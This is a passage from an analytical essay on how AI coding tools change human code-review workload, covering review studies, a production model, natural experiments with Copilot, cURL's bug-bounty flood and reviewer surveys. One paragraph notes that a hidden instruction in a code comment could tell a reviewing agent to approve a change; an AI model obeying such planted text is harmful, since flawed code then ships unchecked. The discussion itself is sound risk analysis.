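| Quickly, starting with agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Measured per line of code, decisions apparently became faster in two of the three groups. But this measure makes review look faster whenever PRs get longer. A two-day decision works out to 8 days per 1,000 lines for a 250-line PR and 5 days for a 400-line PR. In those two groups, reviews involving agents were more likely to concern large changes. Part of the gain is probably real, because PRs that agents reviewed first, or that several agents reviewed, were also less likely to wait more than two days for a decision, whatever their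 size.

Zhong and colleagues measured review quality by counting warning signs, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of PRs with only human reviewers, and in 78% to 94% of PRs where AI took part. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's PRs, which a bot that reviews everything will always trigger. The finding that AI failed to improve review quality is therefore weaker than it sounds. The study also did not track bugs, and its measure flags most human-only reviews.

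The sequence of comments is more informative. When a language model joined a review that people had begun, the people wrote a median of four comments, twice as many as when no AI was involved. Agents reduced people's part in the review. In the faster kinds of review, an agent usually posted a summary of the change first and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer approved a bug fix with the words "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." This is close to a silent approval, but a count of comments would record it as a substantive review.

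### More code than finished software

If review delays AI-written code, developers should write much more than they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who now appear not to use AI use it privately. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

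In the paper's main comparison, all the tools together raised commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 180% and releases by 30%. The gap is a little misleading because only the 180% includes work by agents that work on their own. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software.

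Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The two substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.25. For a single stage where both count equally, this means

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26%. Most of the benefit of faster coding has arrived by the time the amount of code has doubled, and after that only more human effort, or less need for it, makes much difference. The equal weights are an assumption for this example. There is a ceiling whatever the weights, but its height depends on them. If human effort had a weight of only one tenth, unlimited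 code would raise output by about 115%, and if it had a weight of nine tenths, by less than 4%.

Review is only part of H. People also test software, decide what to release and deal with users. Much of the shrinkage comes before review, since 741% more lines became only 65% more PRs. If those lines are in the PRs, the average PR is about five times as long, which adds review work that a count of PRs doesn't measure. Lack of demand could be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, and a developer with no users has little reason to publish another release.

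### Whether human code review should end

Monperrus thinks most human code review should end. He argues that AI agents can already find defects, enforce style and explain code at least as well as a colleague, and that the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, cannot last. Agents keep producing more code while reviewers have the same number of hours, so the queue grows. Under pressure, people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so review delays the code without protecting the company. He proposes that a second, independent agent review the code, while a person reads a summary and steps in when the agents are unsure or the change is risky. Human approval would remain for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

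The prediction that review turns into a formality partly fits the company with the mandate, where the queue grew, silent approvals became more common, and a bypass followed. It doesn't fit the 700 companies, whose reviewers demanded changes far more often after agents were introduced. Human review can apparently stay demanding at moderate volumes, but merging becomes slower.

The earlier rule for selective review, that a review is worth its cost when p × d × L > k, explains part of the dispute. Suppose a half-hour review costs $30 and reviewers catch 39% of errors, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the coding experiment. If an error costs $1,000, review pays when more than 7.7% of PRs contain one. An AI check that lowered that share from 10% to 3% would make human review a waste of money, as Monperrus says. If an error costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.08% and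 a person should review the code with or without the AI check, which supports his exception for high-risk changes.

Nobody has reliable figures for how many errors remain after an agent's review. Monperrus lists this among the open research questions, along with whether one agent can catch another's mistakes. He concedes that without a controlled comparison, claims that agents are better or worse than people rest on "proxy evidence". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that agents have already made human review redundant. Much of his evidence concerns how well agents write and repair code, rather than how well they review it. He suggests using several different models, in case the reviewing agent has the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code.

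He also acknowledges that someone could hide an instruction in a code comment that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change. Human review does not have this danger, and no complete defence against it exists. The danger is greatest in open-source projects, where strangers submit code and maintainers most need help with their workload. It is unclear whether adding an AI reviewer provides that help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled more PRs after one was added, and the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of high volume.

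Some institutions want a person to approve changes whatever the error rate. GitHub, for example, does not count Copilot's reviews toward a required approval. Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests and security scanners block a release without naming a person responsible for each verdict. The comparison is imperfect because a test that wrongly blocks a release causes a delay that someone will investigate, while an agent that wrongly approves a change lets the error take effect, perhaps without anyone noticing.

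Most open-source projects have not even decided what AI may write. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which 35% of projects had a policy permitting AI-assisted contributions, 10% banned them, 23% planned a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merges almost nothing without review, but a minority skip it for some changes. In that minority, 25% of agent-written bug fixes went in unreviewed, as did 41% of changes that reorganise code and 69% of changes to tests. For human-written PRs, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. A faulty test could weaken the check on every later change under Monperrus's alternative to human review, which depends on tests to catch what the agents miss. Projects probably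 consider tests safe to merge unreviewed because users never run them.

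## Natural experiments in open-source software

In all these records, review changed after AI tools arrived, but so did much else, including the number of developers and the amount of code each one wrote. To isolate the effect of a tool, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, an event that brings the tool to some people and not to others without anyone having planned a study. They usually analyse it by *difference-in-differences*, much as He and colleagues did for output at the company with the mandate:

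estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose maintainers who adopt a tool go from 20 PRs a month to 30, while those who have not yet adopted it go from 20 to 26. The method subtracts the second increase from the first, giving an estimated effect of 4 extra PRs a month instead of 10. It is least reliable when people choose whether and when to adopt, because their output may have been about to change anyway.

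### Who reviews the extra code

In June 2021, GitHub gave a limited group of users a preview of Copilot, which then suggested code but did not review it. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++. The data cover 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, and 1,699 contributors, from a year before the launch to a year after.

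Projects in the supported languages gained more code, mostly from people who had contributed little before. Among the least active contributors, commits rose by 43.5% and PRs by 17.7%. PRs also needed 2.4% more commits after submission, which suggests the first versions were slightly worse. Core contributors, the most active quarter, reviewed 6.5% more PRs and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helps newcomers write code and leaves experts to check and repair it.

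The increase in reviewing is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it seems too small to explain the drop in commits. If a core contributor spends 5 hours a week on review, reviewing 6.5% more PRs would take her about 20 extra minutes a week, unless each review also became much longer. The study counts reviews but does not measure how long they take.

Part of the drop in commits may be a statistical artefact. The study identified core contributors by how much they had committed before the launch, and people tend to slow down after an unusually busy year and speed up after a quiet one, with or without Copilot. Comparing core contributors with equally busy people who worked in other languages would remove this effect, but the study's equation has no separate term for how those people changed. This objection applies less to the increase in reviewing, because a slowdown after a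 busy year should have reduced reviewing too.

Xu and colleagues also could not see which developers used Copilot, only which programming language they worked in. The effect on actual users may therefore have been larger. But Copilot was then far weaker than current AI agents, so the study is better evidence about who does the extra review than about how much of it there is today.

### Software that reviews

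Copilot's release in 2021 increased the supply of code without adding review capacity. Testing whether faster review itself attracts submissions requires studying a tool that speeds up review.

The first such tools were rule-based bots, which run fixed checks on a PR and ask the contributor for missing information before a maintainer looks at it. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2022) used regression discontinuity to look for a break in each project's monthly figures when it adopted a bot, and then interviewed developers. After adoption, projects had more merged PRs and fewer unmerged ones, and they rejected PRs faster. Maintainers and contributors also communicated less, which fits the idea that bots took over routine exchanges and saved maintainers some work. However, the method has no comparison group, so anything else a project did when it installed the bot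 would look like an effect of the bot. Since merged PRs rose while unmerged ones fell, the results also don't show whether people submitted more in total.

In February 2025, GitHub released Copilot Reviewer, which uses a language model to comment on code. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, three of the researchers behind the 2021 Copilot study followed maintainers of Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026. During that time, 689 adopted the tool and 1,902 did not. Maintainers count as adopters from the first time Copilot reviews a PR they also handle. The table gives the average changes relative to maintainers who had not yet adopted it.

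| Monthly measure for each maintainer | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| PRs reviewed | +10% |
| Comments per PR | +14% |
| PRs from human accounts | +8% |
| PRs from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human PR | −14% |
| Files changed per human PR | −34% |
| Lines added per bot PR | +4% |

The number of PRs changed sharply over time, which the averages don't show. PRs from human accounts jumped in the first month, fell back to their old level and ended up below the comparison group, while PRs from bot accounts kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that open a PR when something triggers them. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they produced 1.7% of all PRs. The study classified PRs by account type, so those from human accounts may include any amount of AI-written code.

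The extra load was small for most maintainers. The typical maintainer in the data reviewed one or two PRs a month, so the increase meant perhaps two or three more a year, although the busiest reviewed about 380 in one month. The 14% rise in comments may include Copilot's own. Maintainers would still have to read Copilot's comments, but those comments would not show that people were reviewing in more depth.

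Human contributors may even have submitted fewer lines of code overall, since 8% more PRs with 14% fewer lines in each gives a total about 7% lower. Some contributors may have split the same change into smaller PRs. The size figures are uncertain, though, because the study has an average PR size for every maintainer in every month, including months when there was presumably no PR to measure.

The study also estimated how quickly PRs merged, using a *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates at which two groups of still-open PRs merge at any given moment. Human PRs that Copilot reviewed had a ratio of 1.042, so they merged at a rate 4.2% higher than PRs it did not review. Bot PRs that Copilot reviewed had a ratio of 0.785, so they merged at a rate 21.5% lower.

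The second figure does not show that Copilot reviews slowed bot PRs, because the comparison group includes all PRs without a Copilot review, both human and bot. The ratio may only mean that bot PRs merge more slowly than human ones. The right comparison would be between bot PRs with and without a Copilot review.

In a version of the analysis that accounts for PR size, PRs of average size merged at a rate 15.7% higher if Copilot reviewed them. The paper stresses that this advantage weakens for larger PRs, but by its coefficients the advantage would disappear only for a PR about 130 times the average size. A faster merge also doesn't necessarily mean less work, since a PR can wait a week for a review that takes ten minutes.

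### Whether faster review attracted the submissions

The tool seems to have prompted people to submit more PRs, producing the first-month jump in human PRs. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that contributors welcomed instant and predictable feedback. But the jump could also reflect projects turning the tool on when they expected a rush of PRs, such as before a release, because GitHub decided only when the tool became available and left maintainers and contributors to decide whether to use it.

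The way the study dates adoption could produce part of the jump by itself. Suppose Copilot reviews one PR in 20 at some project. A maintainer who handles 2 PRs in a month has a 10% chance of seeing one Copilot reviewed, while one who handles 40 has an 87% chance. Adoption dates will therefore tend to fall in busy periods, and the quieter months that follow will look like a decline. The researchers leave out the first PR that Copilot reviewed for each maintainer, but this removes only one PR from the busy period. They also got similar results after excluding PRs that owners submitted to their own projects, which makes it less likely that maintainers were just sending themselves more work but does not fix the timing problem.

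Induced submissions don't explain the later months well. If people submit more because review is fast, they should keep doing so while it stays fast, but the number of human PRs fell below the comparison group's. The paper suggests that the excitement wore off, that contributors delegated more work to bots, or that an AI reviewer discouraged some people. Its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

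The steady rise in bot PRs isn't good evidence either. A bot that opens a PR for each new library release will do so no matter how long review takes. If bots open more PRs, someone has probably installed more bots or changed their settings, and a maintainer who does that may also be more likely to turn on Copilot Reviewer. The two changes would then have a common cause.

Even if the tool did cause the extra human PRs, the study cannot show whether it saved work overall. Under the earlier formula, faster review adds to total hours when ε, the strength of submitters' response, is above 1. Dividing the rise in human PRs by the rise in the merge rate gives an ε of about 1.9 with the 4.2% estimate, which implies that faster review adds work, and about 0.5 with the 15.7% estimate, which implies that it saves work. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the merge rate can stand in for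 reviewers' minutes. GitHub could find out by turning the tool on for a random half of the projects that ask for it.

### cURL ends its bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people who report real security flaws. The open-source project cURL, whose software transfers data and has perhaps thirty billion installations, ran one for over six years. According to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, the programme collected almost 600 reports, eventually at a rate of three or four a week, and a team of seven maintainers assessed them. AI then made it easy for anyone to write a convincing-looking report and submit it in the hope of a reward. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, of December 20, 2025, that twelve reports had arrived in one week through HackerOne, the site cURL used for the bounty, and that the team had confirmed none.

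The project first tried to discourage nonsense reports while keeping the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, it used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

cURL stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". On the project's own account, then, these were induced submissions, although what attracted them was money and not quick review.

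Reports became less frequent at first, but in *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions. The project had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the move might have caused the drop. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*.

By late April, cURL was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. The reports were also much better. Invented problems had largely disappeared, and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, although almost every reporter now used AI. A month later, cURL was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). On one public holiday, 18 reports arrived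 within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026.

Ending the reward therefore reduced the load for a few weeks at most, though the volume might have grown even more with the bounty in place. A proper test would compare cURL with similar projects that kept paying. The closest evidence is an informal poll in which people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The poll has no figures, but a trend in so many projects probably comes from better AI tools rather than from cURL's decision.

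Better reports also take longer to handle. The team can close a false report once it recognizes that the report is false. Stenberg lists the further steps a real one requires: judging how serious the flaw is, writing a patch, finding out when the bug entered the code, writing a public advisory, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. If a false report takes one hour and a real one takes ten, increasing the share of real reports from 5% to 15% would raise the average time per report from 1.45 hours to 2.35 hours, an increase of more than 60%.

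Stenberg was spending almost all his days on these reports by May. He asked companies that use cURL to pay for more developers, but did not expect much to change. So the project limited its review instead, announcing in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July.

Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that one report came to his private email address during the month, and he ignored it. The maintainers took time off and reviewed some of the PRs that had waited while they handled security reports. Nobody bought a support contract, although paying customers could still get help. Reports barely slowed at the projects that did not pause and where Stenberg is also on the security team, so cURL's quiet month came from closing its queue rather than from a general lull. It is less clear whether the pause prevented any reports or only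 delayed them. Stenberg expected a rush in August, and in the autumn he still saw no end to the flood of reports.

Some of the reports are very valuable. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. cURL had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. cURL then signed up for the service, and in early November it received 45 more findings in a single email, about three months' worth at the old rate of three or four a week. The maintainers could sort them only by examining each one. As Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, all minor. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

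They could not refuse to look at minor flaws either. Vulnerabilities get an identifier in a public catalogue called CVE, and if cURL declines to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. The project has instead raised the threshold for a minor vulnerability, so more reports end up as ordinary bugs. Since October 26, it has also handled all but the most serious reports in public. This gives attackers more time to study flaws before they are fixed, a risk Stenberg accepts for less serious ones. He does not expect public handling to reduce the work per report, but he hopes people outside the team will take on some of it.

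## What reviewers report about their work

Stenberg's posts describe how review affected one maintainer's days, which can't be learned from a count of reports. Surveys and interviews provide such accounts from many more people. They also identify work that leaves no trace in a repository, such as figuring out what an author was trying to do. They are less reliable on hours, which people estimate from memory, and on causes.

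### Hours and volume at one company

The largest study of this kind is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Kaia Newman and three Microsoft researchers. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, presumably Microsoft, and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours of review a week. Monperrus gives 4 to 6 hours for large organisations before AI agents, but that figure describes different people, and the study has no earlier figure for its own respondents.

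Among the interviewees, the number of PRs reviewed was a poor measure of the hours spent reviewing them. One developer reported reviewing 30 PRs a week in 1 to 2 hours, or 2 to 4 minutes each. Another reported spending about ten times as long on fewer PRs, with 22 taking 11 to 20 hours, or 30 to 55 minutes each.

In the survey, 62% of respondents said that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had been difficult in the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Among those who could compare, 56% said it had become harder since authors began using AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

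Only 9% of the 28,130 people who received the survey gave usable answers, and struggling reviewers may have been more likely to reply. If they were three times as likely, a true share of 35% struggling would show up as 62%. The most overloaded reviewers may also have been too busy to answer, which would bias the result the other way. The researchers sampled people who had commented on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who only approved PRs without commenting. This exclusion probably raises the median hours.

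### What makes review harder

Newman and colleagues asked people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring arrived whether certain problems now came up more or less often. Only 242 to 317 people answered each of these questions.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
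| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The PR lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's response did not address comments | 24% | 31% |
| The PR's description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of code changes improved while authors became less able to justify the changes. Both can happen at once because an AI agent can write the code and a clear description of it. A reviewer may then be reading a good description of a change that no person has thought through, and she has to work out for herself whether the change makes sense.

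Interviewees also blamed pressure to produce. One said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another ended up coaching an author's AI agent through his review comments, and lost that time when the agent failed.

The interviewees were gloomier than the survey respondents. They complained of repeated mistakes, ignored comments and authors who did not respect their time, but survey respondents said all three had become less common. The researchers had recruited 17 of the 24 interviewees by working down a list of the busiest reviewers in two large repositories. Some of the burden may therefore fall on a small group of busy reviewers, many of whom work on old code that AI handles badly, and a company-wide average would not show this.

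Most respondents said that using AI to help them review had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). But those who used it more, or saw more AI comments on the PRs they reviewed, did not find it easier to keep up. Respondents who had used AI at all reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't.

Overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try the tools, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. The workload can also grow even when reviews get faster. If AI cuts the time per PR by 30% and the number of PRs rises by 50%, total review hours rise by 5%.

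### Who bears the cost

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of these, 77.8% reported more PRs needing review since AI-authored PRs became common. Low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers were a problem for 60.7%, but a major one for only 25.9%.

Many respondents felt that authors were passing work on to them. One wrote that the arrangement is unfair and unsustainable "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In that case the project loses 50 minutes, but a manager who measures only authors' output will see a gain. Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer *reviewability debt*. It arises when a PR looks complete but nobody has settled what it is for, what its scope is, whether it works or who will maintain it.

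The researchers could classify 128 people's answers about effort, and 43% of those people described this kind of strain. The question was about code produced with little human effort, so the figure is better evidence of how reviewers feel in that situation than of how often it happens.

Reviewers shift some of the burden to authors, who then spend time preparing PRs and waiting for review. About two-thirds of reviewers want an AI-authored PR to pass automated tests before they start reviewing it, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Nearly 65% put off or skip PRs with vague, generic AI-written descriptions.

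Respondents also said they would trust AI-written code less even after it passed its tests. If a change reorganised code without altering what it did, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about human code always came first and the question about AI code emphasised explanation more. At the company with the mandate to double its PRs, AI-labelled PRs received only 9% more human comments than others. Reviewers may well be stricter in a questionnaire than at work, although comments and willingness to accept are different measures.

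Reviewers may also describe themselves as more lenient than they are. Only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's PR that looked like unmodified AI output, and more than half would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. But Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 281 projects' AI policies in which closing PRs aggressively was the most common countermeasure. They suggest that projects with many submissions may need harsher rules, or that respondents gave the answer that sounded better.

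At the large company in *Level Up!*, the most popular remedies also moved work to authors. When asked which two organisational or workflow changes helped most, 27% of respondents chose expecting authors to review their own PRs before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code came third, with 19%. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review, although 31% had used this or seen it used. The highest-ranked way of using AI for review was having authors run an AI check before asking for human review.

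These rankings are opinions, not measured results, and people answering as reviewers may favour remedies that give the work to someone else. An hour of self-review costs the company as much as an hour of a colleague's time. Self-review therefore saves money only if authors find problems faster than reviewers would, which is plausible when they know their own code but less so when an agent wrote it.

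### Duties beyond reading the code

Of 322 respondents in the *Level Up!* survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said the shift happened because AI dealt with the small defects, which freed them to think about design. Others said they no longer had time to read everything. Reviewers in either position could truthfully report the shift, but those in the second are reviewing less thoroughly than before.

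Some of the new review work may be design discussion that used to happen before the PR. 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a PR, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives different figures, which its table lists for another question.) If developers now settle designs in the PR instead of in earlier conversations, review has grown without any increase in the total work.

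Reviewers now also supervise AI review tools. Of those asked how they respond to AI-generated review comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. Many also write instructions for the tools, and some revise these instructions after seeing the tools' mistakes.

Developers who run coding agents themselves have a still wider set of duties. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users in July and August 2025 and sorted their work into four kinds:

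- **Setting limits beforehand.** Developers list things the agent must never delete, or maintain a file of instructions about the code base.
- **Planning with the agent.** They revise its plan, break the job into pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves.
- **Monitoring it as it works.** Hardly anyone did this, probably because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly.
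- **Reviewing the result.** This was the duty they discussed most, and they often had to repeat it, since an agent asked to fix one thing may change others.

Of these duties, only reviewing the result clearly counts as human review. Developers plan partly to save review time later, but planning may not appear in a review budget. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the duties look like ordinary good engineering. They also asked interviewees what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and those questions helped shape the categories. The interviews show that the duties exist but not how many hours they take. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, so this study and the larger survey probably describe much the same workplace.

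The interviewees had also found ways to review faster. They took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. In the coding experiment, a reviewer who relied on the tests would have missed every silent defect. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The developer apparently read carefully, but may not have known enough to spot a mistake.

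Mentoring has also become a smaller part of the role. In the large survey, 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Several of Rahman and colleagues' respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on PRs that looked like raw AI output. That saves reviewers time now, but if teaching was one of the main benefits of code review, as older research at Microsoft suggests, the company gets less from each hour of review.

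### What developers expected in 2025

Much of this matches what developers had predicted. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. 47% expected to spend more time on review over the next five years, 30% about the same and 23% less.

Their median was about 3 hours a week, compared with 6 to 10 hours in the 2026 survey a year later. The two surveys can't reliably show how much review time grew, because they covered different companies and the later one selected people who had recently commented on code. A better sign of change is that 34% of those who answered a question in the 2026 survey said they had begun setting aside more time for review. That figure leaves out anyone who spends more time on review without thinking of it as a strategy.

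Several developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected AI to produce more code than people could comfortably read, and both of the other surveys report greater volume or more trouble keeping up with it. One developer predicted that "we will have to review code and also the AI review of the code", which is now routine at the large company. Others thought AI would remove the basic mistakes before a person looked, but that has happened only in part. In 2026, 54% of users said that at least half the time, AI comments failed to catch all the important issues.

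They also expected to review more kinds of material. The increase was small for production code, which 86% already reviewed and 89% expected to review, and larger for tests, configuration files and documentation. Reviewers in 2026 instead describe their work expanding to include design decisions, authors' intentions and the AI's own comments.

### Outside software

Evidence from other occupations is thinner. In a poll by JUST Capital, an American organisation that surveys the public about business, 34% of workers said their workload had grown since their company started using AI, including 10% who said it had grown significantly. They attributed the extra work mostly to managing and checking AI output, such as reviewing drafts and catching errors. The poll covers workers in general, and presumably few of them have review as their main job, so it is stronger evidence that checking is spreading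 into other jobs than that companies are creating jobs for reviewers.

Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, companies may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI-generated content more and sign it off faster. This would also leave fewer people to become future experts. They present this as a risk, not a measured trend, but it would be easy to miss in a company's accounts. Junior reviewers earn less and finish sooner, so the cost per reviewed item would fall even as reviewers missed more errors.

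## Staffing records in content moderation

Few employers publish how many reviewers they have. The large social media companies have given numbers since the late 2000s, at first in interviews and testimony to American politicians, and more recently in disclosures required by European law. The numbers show reviewer pools growing for about a decade and then shrinking, but the companies have not always counted the same kinds of workers.

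### Who counts as a moderator

In 2009, Newsweek reported that about 150 of Facebook's 850 employees policed the site. In May 2017, after several people posted videos of violence, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that 4,500 people reviewed user reports and that he would add 3,000. Facebook counted 7,500 reviewers in July 2018 and about 15,000 by December.

Facebook also published a larger number that covered everyone who worked on safety and security. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2017 that this group would double from 10,000. It reached 30,000 in late 2018 and 40,000 in 2021. In late 2018, about half of the group reviewed content, and the rest included engineers who did not. Meta's figure for reviewers in January 2022 was still just over 15,000, so using 40,000 as the number of moderators overstates it by a factor of about 2.7.

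The best-known figures for YouTube and TikTok cover broad groups of staff. In December 2017, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, set a goal of having more than 10,000 people across Google work on content that might break its rules. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told the Senate in January 2024 that the company had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide. TikTok has reported lower numbers under European law for its EU moderators alone. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) gives 6,287 for late 2023 and 6,354 for the first half of 2024. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Shopifreaks, 2026) gives the latest figure as 3,738, up 64 from six months earlier.

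The table compares these counts with monthly users where both figures exist. Facebook's user figures are worldwide and come from the company's results for the nearest quarter. TikTok's cover the EU, and the two earlier ones come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

| Date | Who is in the count | People | Monthly users | People per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
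| 2009 | Facebook employees who police the site | 150 | 200 million | 0.8 |
| May 2017 | Facebook reviewers | 4,500 | 1.94 billion | 2.3 |
| July 2018 | Facebook reviewers | 7,500 | 2.23 billion | 3.4 |
| December 2018 | Facebook reviewers | 15,000 | 2.32 billion | 6.5 |
| January 2022 | Meta's reviewers at partner companies | 15,000 | 2.91 billion | 5.2 |
| 2018 (goal) | Everyone at Google who handles content that may break its rules | 10,000 | – | – |
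| January 2024 | TikTok trust and safety staff, worldwide | 40,000 | – | – |
| Late 2023 | TikTok moderators for the EU | 6,287 | 136 million | 46 |
| Early 2024 | TikTok moderators for the EU | 6,354 | – | – |
| Late 2025 | TikTok moderators for the EU | 3,674 | 178 million | 21 |
| Early 2026 | TikTok moderators for the EU | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

The people Newsweek counted were employees, while the 15,000 in January 2022 worked for outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. The Tech Portal puts Meta's contract moderators at "tens of thousands" but gives no source. A company can shrink its pool of contract reviewers by letting a contract end, without changing its own headcount.

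### Whether staff outgrew users

Between 2009 and 2018, the number of Facebook users grew 12-fold and the number of reviewers 100-fold. Most of the increase in reviewers came between May 2017 and December 2018, when Facebook more than tripled their number while its users grew by 20%. The number of reviewers then stayed about level for three years while users kept increasing, so the number of reviewers per user had fallen by a fifth by January 2022.

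This pattern fits unequal blame better than Parkinson's law, in which staff grow by 5% or 6% a year whatever happens. Facebook hired after failures that made the news, and did not reverse the hiring once the coverage faded.

But the number of users is a poor measure of moderators' workload, much as the number of ships was of the Admiralty's. Facebook's users in 2009 spoke fewer languages, mostly posted text and photos, and could not broadcast live video. If the average user produced eight times as much reviewable material in 2018 as in 2009, the work would have grown about as fast as the staff. Facebook has not published the figures that would settle this, such as how many items its reviewers decided each year or how many hours they took. The reviewers also handled Instagram posts, so counting only Facebook's users makes the ratio of reviewers to users too high.

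In the EU, by contrast, TikTok's moderators fell by 41% between late 2023 and early 2026 while its users grew by 39%, leaving 57% fewer moderators per user. This ratio is not comparable with Facebook's, because TikTok's covers a group of rich countries with two dozen official languages and Facebook's covers the world. TikTok could have kept the review load per moderator steady only by having people review a much smaller share of posts or spend less time on each.

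### How the work multiplied

A platform can create a lot of review work even if the number of posts stays the same. It can do this most directly by installing software that looks for violations, because software flags far more than users report.

Suppose users post 1,000,000 comments a month, 1% of which break the rules, and report 5,000 of them. At 2 minutes each, the reports take 167 hours to review. The platform then adds a classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable comments. It flags 8,000 violations and 19,800 acceptable comments, so 71% of its flags are wrong, and reviewing them all would take 927 hours. With a higher threshold for flagging, a classifier that catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable comments would produce about 8,000 flags, which would take 266 hours to review. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many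 reviewers the platform needs, perhaps without thinking of it as a staffing decision.

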